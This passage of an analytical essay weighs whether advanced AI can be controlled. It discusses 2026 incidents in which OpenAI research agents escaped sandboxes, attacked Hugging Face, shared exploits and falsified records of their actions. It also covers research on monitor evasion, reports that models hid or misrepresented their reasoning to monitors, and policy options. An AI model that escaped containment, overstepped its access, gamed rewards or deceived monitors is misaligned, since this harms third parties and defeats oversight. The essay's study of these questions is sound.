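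OpenAI largely agrees. It says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. But it also wants several independent controls for each purpose, and it wants its own AI agents to test those controls by constantly attacking them. After the incident, it removed the package service from that research environment.

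It is important that barriers fail independently. If three barriers each miss one attempt in 100, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one attempt in a million. But if all three depend on the same shared service, an agent that takes over that service can get past all of them, and the figure may be closer to one in 100. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned, so hundreds of them could soon use a hole that one had found.

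This reply refutes the claim that the escapes prove containment is hopeless. It doesn't show that well-designed containment would have stopped these agents, since nobody tested it against them. Its supporters could also give the same reply after every future escape, unless they say in advance which designs they expect to work.

### Measuring how close models are to a loss of control

Researchers have also tried to estimate the danger without waiting for another incident. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November, score each model on three factors. These are misaligned motive (M), the capability to cause harm (C) and the ability to evade monitoring (E). The overall score is their product:

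loss-of-control score = M × C × E.

Because the factors are multiplied, a model scores low if any one of them is low. A model with M = 0.5, C = 0.6 and E = 0.4 scores 0.12. If its successor's capability (C) rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the score rises to 0.18. If the developer also halves the misaligned motive (M), the score falls to 0.09. Cotra worries about capability rising without the misaligned motive falling. Security engineers would rather lower E by making agents easier to detect.

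The researchers scored 13 models on 29 sets of tasks, then tested them in 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure when an agent both achieved a harmful aim and got past the monitor. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, so the scores accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, and the scores accounted for about 32% of the variation. Capability alone didn't explain the differences. For example, Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2, although the two were similarly capable.

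This is a promising way to rank models, but a score of 0.12 doesn't mean a 12% chance of losing control. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones. Some of the simulated cases also included instructions to do something harmful and conceal it, so a "failure" could partly reflect obedience, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The monitor was an older model, GPT-4.1, which read the agent's record only after the agent had finished. A better monitor that could interrupt the agent would presumably have caught more.

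### Staff fears about unreleased models

Outsiders know the least about the most capable models. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debate. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors.

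If that is right, it is worse news than the summer's escapes. Several of the best findings about those escapes came from reading what the agents had written to themselves. METR noticed that the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even while falsifying records of their actions. If newer models do disguise their reasoning, investigators will lose much of that evidence, and monitors that depend on it will become less reliable.

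But little in the report can be checked. Its sources are anonymous, and it doesn't describe the tests, the defences used or how often containment failed. "Difficult, if not impossible" could describe a model that gets out of every sandbox its developer can build, or one that got out of a few poorly built ones. People who are worried may also be more likely to talk to a journalist. Even the worried insiders disagree, since some think the problem is fixable and others want companies to stop training new models.

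Neither company dismissed the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The 2026 incidents support that last point, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one OpenAI never intended to release.

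### What would tell the readings apart

The escapes can't show whether advanced AI is inherently uncontrollable, because they involved a few models in a few environments, some of them badly configured, and Yampolskiy's claim is about every possible method of control. They also can't show how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use, because the evaluators had asked for hacking and removed the safeguards meant to prevent it. The escapes required both security holes and agents motivated to exploit them, so they don't prove that either security or motivation was the real cause.

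Researchers could separate the two causes by changing one at a time. They could test the same model in the old environment and in a much stronger one, then repeat the test with a version of the model trained not to cheat. If the stronger environment contains both versions, and continues to contain models as they improve, the first reading looks better. If new models keep escaping from environments that independent experts approved beforehand, and each repair fails sooner than the one before, that would favour Cotra's reading.

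These tests would have to be large. If 30,000 independent runs produce no escapes, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 10,000. At that rate, an evaluation with 50,000 agents could still produce five escapes. Agents that communicate aren't independent, so the uncertainty would be greater.

According to The Decoder, METR has suggested a more direct way to investigate motivation. It wants independent root-cause investigations after serious incidents, including experiments that retrain a model without parts of its training data. If a model trained without impossible tasks no longer tried to break out, developers could fix the problem fairly easily by removing those tasks. If it still tried, the motivation would have deeper causes.

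Even a long period without escapes might be hard to interpret, because models increasingly recognise when people are testing them and might behave better in tests than elsewhere. Records from ordinary work would help. If they showed that agents given difficult jobs and the freedom to misbehave mostly reported being stuck, as a good employee would, that would be better evidence of improved motivation than any number of evaluations without escapes.

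## Controls or influence over developers: what each view implies

Nobody has such records yet, and companies and governments have to decide what to do without them. The two views seem to give them opposite advice. People who accept inherent uncontrollability often reason like this:

1. No possible method could keep a sufficiently capable AI under control.
2. So nothing that people do once such a system exists can make it safe.
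3. Developers decide whether it ever exists.
4. So people should concentrate on influencing developers, and security controls are a distraction.

People who accept the extension view tend to reason like this:

1. Organisations can adapt known security controls to AI agents.
2. Most of them have not yet done so properly.
3. So people should concentrate on applying the controls, and restrictions on developers are unnecessary.

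Either conclusion could be wrong even if the view behind it is right.

### If no control could hold a superintelligence

The first argument reasons from superintelligence, which nobody has built, to advice about controls people need now. Yampolskiy calls such controls temporary, but temporary controls can still be useful. If a company's coding agent can read customers' card numbers, removing that access prevents thefts this year, whatever happens with superintelligence.

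Controls can also give people more time to negotiate a treaty or, if Yampolskiy is wrong, to find a better method of control. If controls halved a 10% yearly risk of a final disaster, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would rise from about 35% to about 60%.

A supporter of the first argument could reply that controls make matters worse in the long run. They make agents safe enough to sell, the sales pay for more capable models, and a few quiet years persuade politicians that nothing needs doing. This is possible, but it assumes that companies would buy far fewer agents if good controls didn't exist, and companies don't seem to be that cautious. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, quotes Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv, who finds that many organisations have no reliable list of the agents they run or the data those agents can reach.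 (Her firm sells help with this problem.)

Influence over developers has to work too. If five developers could build a superintelligence and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back for the next decade, the chance that all five hold back is about 59%. A prohibition also has to last, and one with the same small chance of failing every year will almost certainly fail eventually, just as a safeguard would.

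Inspectors have one advantage over people trying to control a finished system, because the huge data centre needed to train a leading model is much easier to find than a hidden aim inside the model. This advantage will shrink if developers learn to train equally capable models with much less computing power. So the case for influencing developers needs evidence that influence works, in addition to evidence that control can't be perfect.

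### If existing controls can be adapted

The second argument leaves out who would have to apply the controls. A deployer can restrict its coding agent's permissions on its own, but only developers can take some of the most important measures.

A company that deploys an agent can tell it not to cheat, but can't change what the model learned from thousands of rewards in training. The company also can't protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them from the developer's machines could run the model without monitoring, and a customer's firewall wouldn't prevent this. Testing before release takes place when a model has no deployers, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such testing.

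Governments have already dealt with a similar problem in software. Since 2023 the US cyber-security agency CISA has urged manufacturers to make products "secure by design", so that customers don't have to find and fix security holes themselves. In 2024 the UK went further and banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer smart devices. Webcam owners could have changed their own passwords, but most people never think of it, and the manufacturer can fix the problem for everyone. Likewise, when a developer trains its model to stop if a target turns out to be real, the fix applies to every customer.

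The table shows who can do what.

| Measure | Developer | Deployer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model not to cheat or attack | Does it | Can only choose another model | Can require tests of the result |
| Protecting model weights | Does it | Cannot help | Can set security standards |
| Testing before release | Does it, or lets outsiders in | Usually has no access | Can require independent audits |
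| Delaying a training run | Can decide alone | Can threaten to buy elsewhere | Can order it, if the law allows |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | Can supply safe default settings | Does it | Can set rules for hospitals, banks and so on |
| Listing agents and logging their actions | Can supply the tools | Does it | Can require records |
| Compensating victims | Pays if liable | Pays if liable | Decides who is liable |

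Open-weight models blur the division. A deployer can retrain one, but the developer can't protect weights it has already published or call them back.

Developers have recently used powers that only they have. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. No customer could have done either, though a large one might have asked for them in its contract.

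Relying on developers alone would be a mistake as well. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that companies can't expect AI providers to police themselves in a way that suits every organisation, because organisations differ in their tolerance for risk. Developers also don't know which of their customers' folders contain sensitive data, such as payroll records.

Both views give people a reason to influence developers. Someone who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable wants developers not to build it, while a security engineer who holds the extension view wants them to build safer products and run their own tests more carefully.

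### A survey of 111 experts

Before the 2026 incidents, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether experts' beliefs about control correlate with what they want developers to do. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied (about 10%) rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

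Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the "controllable tool" cluster think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and that humans can simply turn off a misbehaving system. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

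Overall, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Respondents who wanted developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon rated that statement 3.4 on average, while those who wanted developers never to build AGI rated it 1.8. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

This fits the idea that people's priorities follow from their views about control, but their priorities could instead shape their views. Someone whose career depends on building AGI soon has a motive to believe that AI can be turned off. Experience may matter too. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15% agreed with the statement about turning AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

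Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. However, people who already worry about AI are more likely to read that research. He also had each participant read one of four short texts, three of which warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. This is some evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments would change people's minds, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

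The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field's diagram connects two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also agreed with something from each cluster. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have thought both.

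Neither cluster matches the extension view very well. The security researchers who want to treat a model as untrusted and possibly hostile hardly see it as an obedient tool, but they still think people can limit it.

Field did not choose the respondents at random, and nobody knows what the 90% who didn't reply think. Even with a random sample, 111 replies would give the 35% figure a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, so their average answers reflect at most about ten people, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. It would be interesting to repeat the question about turning AI off now that agents have broken into real companies.

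### A prohibition with two conditions

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, is the proposal closest to Yampolskiy's view. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its website. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

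People can support the statement while believing, like Yudkowsky, that control is possible but that developers won't find out how to achieve it in time. If Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible, scientists could never truthfully say that the first condition was satisfied, and a temporary prohibition would become permanent. The wording is politically useful because both groups can sign it, but they would probably disagree about how much evidence should end the ban.

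The statement also doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus, or at what point a very capable model becomes a superintelligence. Leaving these questions to later negotiation might be reasonable for a public appeal of about two sentences, but a law would have to settle them.

The proposed ban would not require the company with the coding agent to change anything, so the company could support it and keep using its sandbox as before. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers praise AI tools as a way to help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

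The public seems sympathetic to a ban on building superintelligence for now. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of respondents in the organisers' own polling agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. Polls by campaigners call for some caution, and people may agree with a ban in principle but dislike what they would have to give up.

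### Capability limits

OpenAI has proposed something between prohibition and business as usual. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

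This proposal assumes that control is possible at some levels of capability, but that nobody should take it for granted at the next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given a reason for it in September, when he said that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

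Any such limit needs a measure, and Pachocki suggests perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the pieces of text that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, if the model gave one piece a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as someone choosing at random among four possibilities. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers also use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

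Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. He also credits OpenAI for publishing its own scores, since they help competitors see how far the company has got.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the drawbacks with figures.

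The first is that loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as capable. His third worry is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. At OpenAI, agents had earned rewards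 for copying software they should have recreated.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit on perplexity might slow capability gains. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for leading developers, a level of capability that would otherwise take two years to reach would take nearly four. Ivanov warns that it may not hold for them. A limit would also give them a strong reason to improve the other stages of training, so the real delay could be shorter.

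Even two extra years might be valuable if people used them to improve monitoring. Kaplan would therefore track not only loss but also a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants people to track AI's share of the work of building new models and whether monitoring is improving. These are harder to measure than loss but closer to what people fear.

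Enforcement is a bigger problem. Constantin points out that OpenAI hasn't proposed a level for the first limit, named anyone to check compliance or described a penalty. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and it reports that pausing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, hurt its competitive position. That is a good reason to doubt that voluntary limits would last.

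### Laws that reach developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Congress has passed no equivalent, but its members have put forward three serious proposals.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

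- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. This would largely write the Trump administration's current approach into law.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

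The proposals don't depend on Yampolskiy being right. Governments inspect aircraft and medicines without thinking that either is uncontrollable, and someone who sees AI agents as awkward software could likewise support evaluating them. The power to limit how fast capabilities grow fits best with the fear that control will fall behind those capabilities.

Measures aimed at developers would have affected the 2026 escapes to different degrees. An approval requirement at release would not by itself have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the agents' message board in May or June, but they might also have let the run continue, as OpenAI's own staff did. Liability would have given OpenAI another reason to stop the run when the alarm went off.

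The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) used the summer's incidents to argue for stronger federal rules. In a September letter to the Senate, it and more than a dozen other organisations asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

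The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) describes the powers over AI developers that the European Commission gained on 2 August. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' escapes as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law is weakest when only the developer can apply controls.

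### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting who may build AI and would rather make society more resilient. In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, makes shocks more sudden when they come.

If the law allowed only three companies to build models that are good at finding software flaws, hospitals and banks would get little practice at defending themselves. If somebody then stole one of the models, they could use it to attack hospitals that might already have fixed their worst flaws had weaker models spread gradually. Putting out every small forest fire creates a similar risk, because dead wood builds up and can fuel a large one.

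Narayanan also warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate power in companies and governments. He would protect things that AI may weaken, such as a free press and equitable labour markets, and considers doing so the best defence against catastrophic risks too. Licensing could concentrate power in the way he describes, because a government that decides who may build advanced AI could favour its friends, and licensed companies would have fewer competitors.

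The argument about sudden shocks is harder to assess. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading models in AISI's cyber tests, so restrictions on only the leading models might not stop their capabilities from spreading for long. But gradual spread hasn't clearly made defenders resilient, since AI models have been finding software flaws much faster than maintainers fix them.

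Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question, as better measurements of an asteroid's path show whether it will hit the Earth. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the danger from AI is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on decisions nobody has yet made. If so, research could improve estimates of the risk but would not settle the question before people had to act. A low risk can also deserve priority if the harm would be large enough.

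The same essay shows that people can reject the idea of AI as normal technology and still oppose slowing down. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason: AI is so abnormal that Western countries can't risk slowing their defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

Resilience is a good answer only to failures from which a society can recover. It is also compatible with some kinds of influence over developers. Incident reports and independent audits need not stop anyone from building AI, and hospitals and banks can use them to learn what to prepare for. They cost money, which is hardest on small companies, but a law can scale its requirements to the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes how the original FRONTIER Act, from July, did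 this.

### A worked choice

This example uses invented numbers to show when limits on developers matter more than controls. Suppose a developer plans a system that has probability q of being uncontrollable. If it is uncontrollable, the loss is 100 with or without controls. If it is controllable, the expected loss from attacks and accidents is 20, or 5 if everyone applies good controls. Limits on developers have a 30% chance of preventing the system from being built, in which case there is no loss.

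With controls alone, the expected loss is 100q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 95q. With limits alone, it is 0.7 × [100q + 20(1 − q)] = 14 + 56q.

| Policy | Expected loss | If q is 10% | If q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 + 80q | 28 | 60 |
| Controls alone | 5 + 95q | 14.5 | 52.5 |
| Limits alone | 14 + 56q | 19.6 | 42 |
| Both | 3.5 + 66.5q | 10.2 | 36.8 |

Limits alone are better than controls alone when q is above 9/39, or about 23%. Using both is better than using either one alone for every q below 100%.

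Expert estimates differ too widely for this threshold to settle which policy is better. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe and LeCun's estimate of less than 1%. These are not quite estimates of q, but if each of them used a similar figure for q and had to choose one policy, Yampolskiy would choose limits and LeCun would choose controls. In this simple model, each should still prefer having both policies to having only one.

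The threshold also depends on how well limits work. If they had only a 10% chance of preventing the system, they would be the better choice only if q were above about 57%, but with a 50% chance, 9% would be enough. If losing control meant extinction, a loss of 100 might be much too small. A loss of 10,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.3%, which is why the no-second-chance premise matters so much to people who want limits.

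The model leaves out the benefits that people would lose if limits prevented a system they could have controlled. If those benefits are worth 30, the threshold rises from 23% to about 38%. Adding limits to controls is also no longer an obvious improvement. If q is 10%, adding limits to controls reduces the average net benefit from 12.5 to 8.75. Limits are worth adding only if q is above 20%.

Some of those benefits could be defensive. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki, who thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems. He wants aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, but he warns against using this need as an excuse for recklessness.

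The model also assumes that a system either gets built or doesn't. But limits might only delay it, which helps much more if people use the time to reduce q. Or limits might stop a careful developer while a careless one in another country builds something similar, with a higher q and worse controls.

People may also be unable to afford both policies. Suppose they have enough money for full controls or full limits, but not both, and splitting it gives them half the effect of each. Controls then reduce the ordinary loss from 20 to 12.5, and limits have a 15% chance of working. The expected loss is about 10.6 + 74.4q, and for every value of q at least one of the undivided policies does better. But the money for the two policies mostly comes from different places. The company pays to put its coding agent in a sandbox, while taxpayers fund a regulator, so cutting the company's security budget would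 not give the regulator more money.
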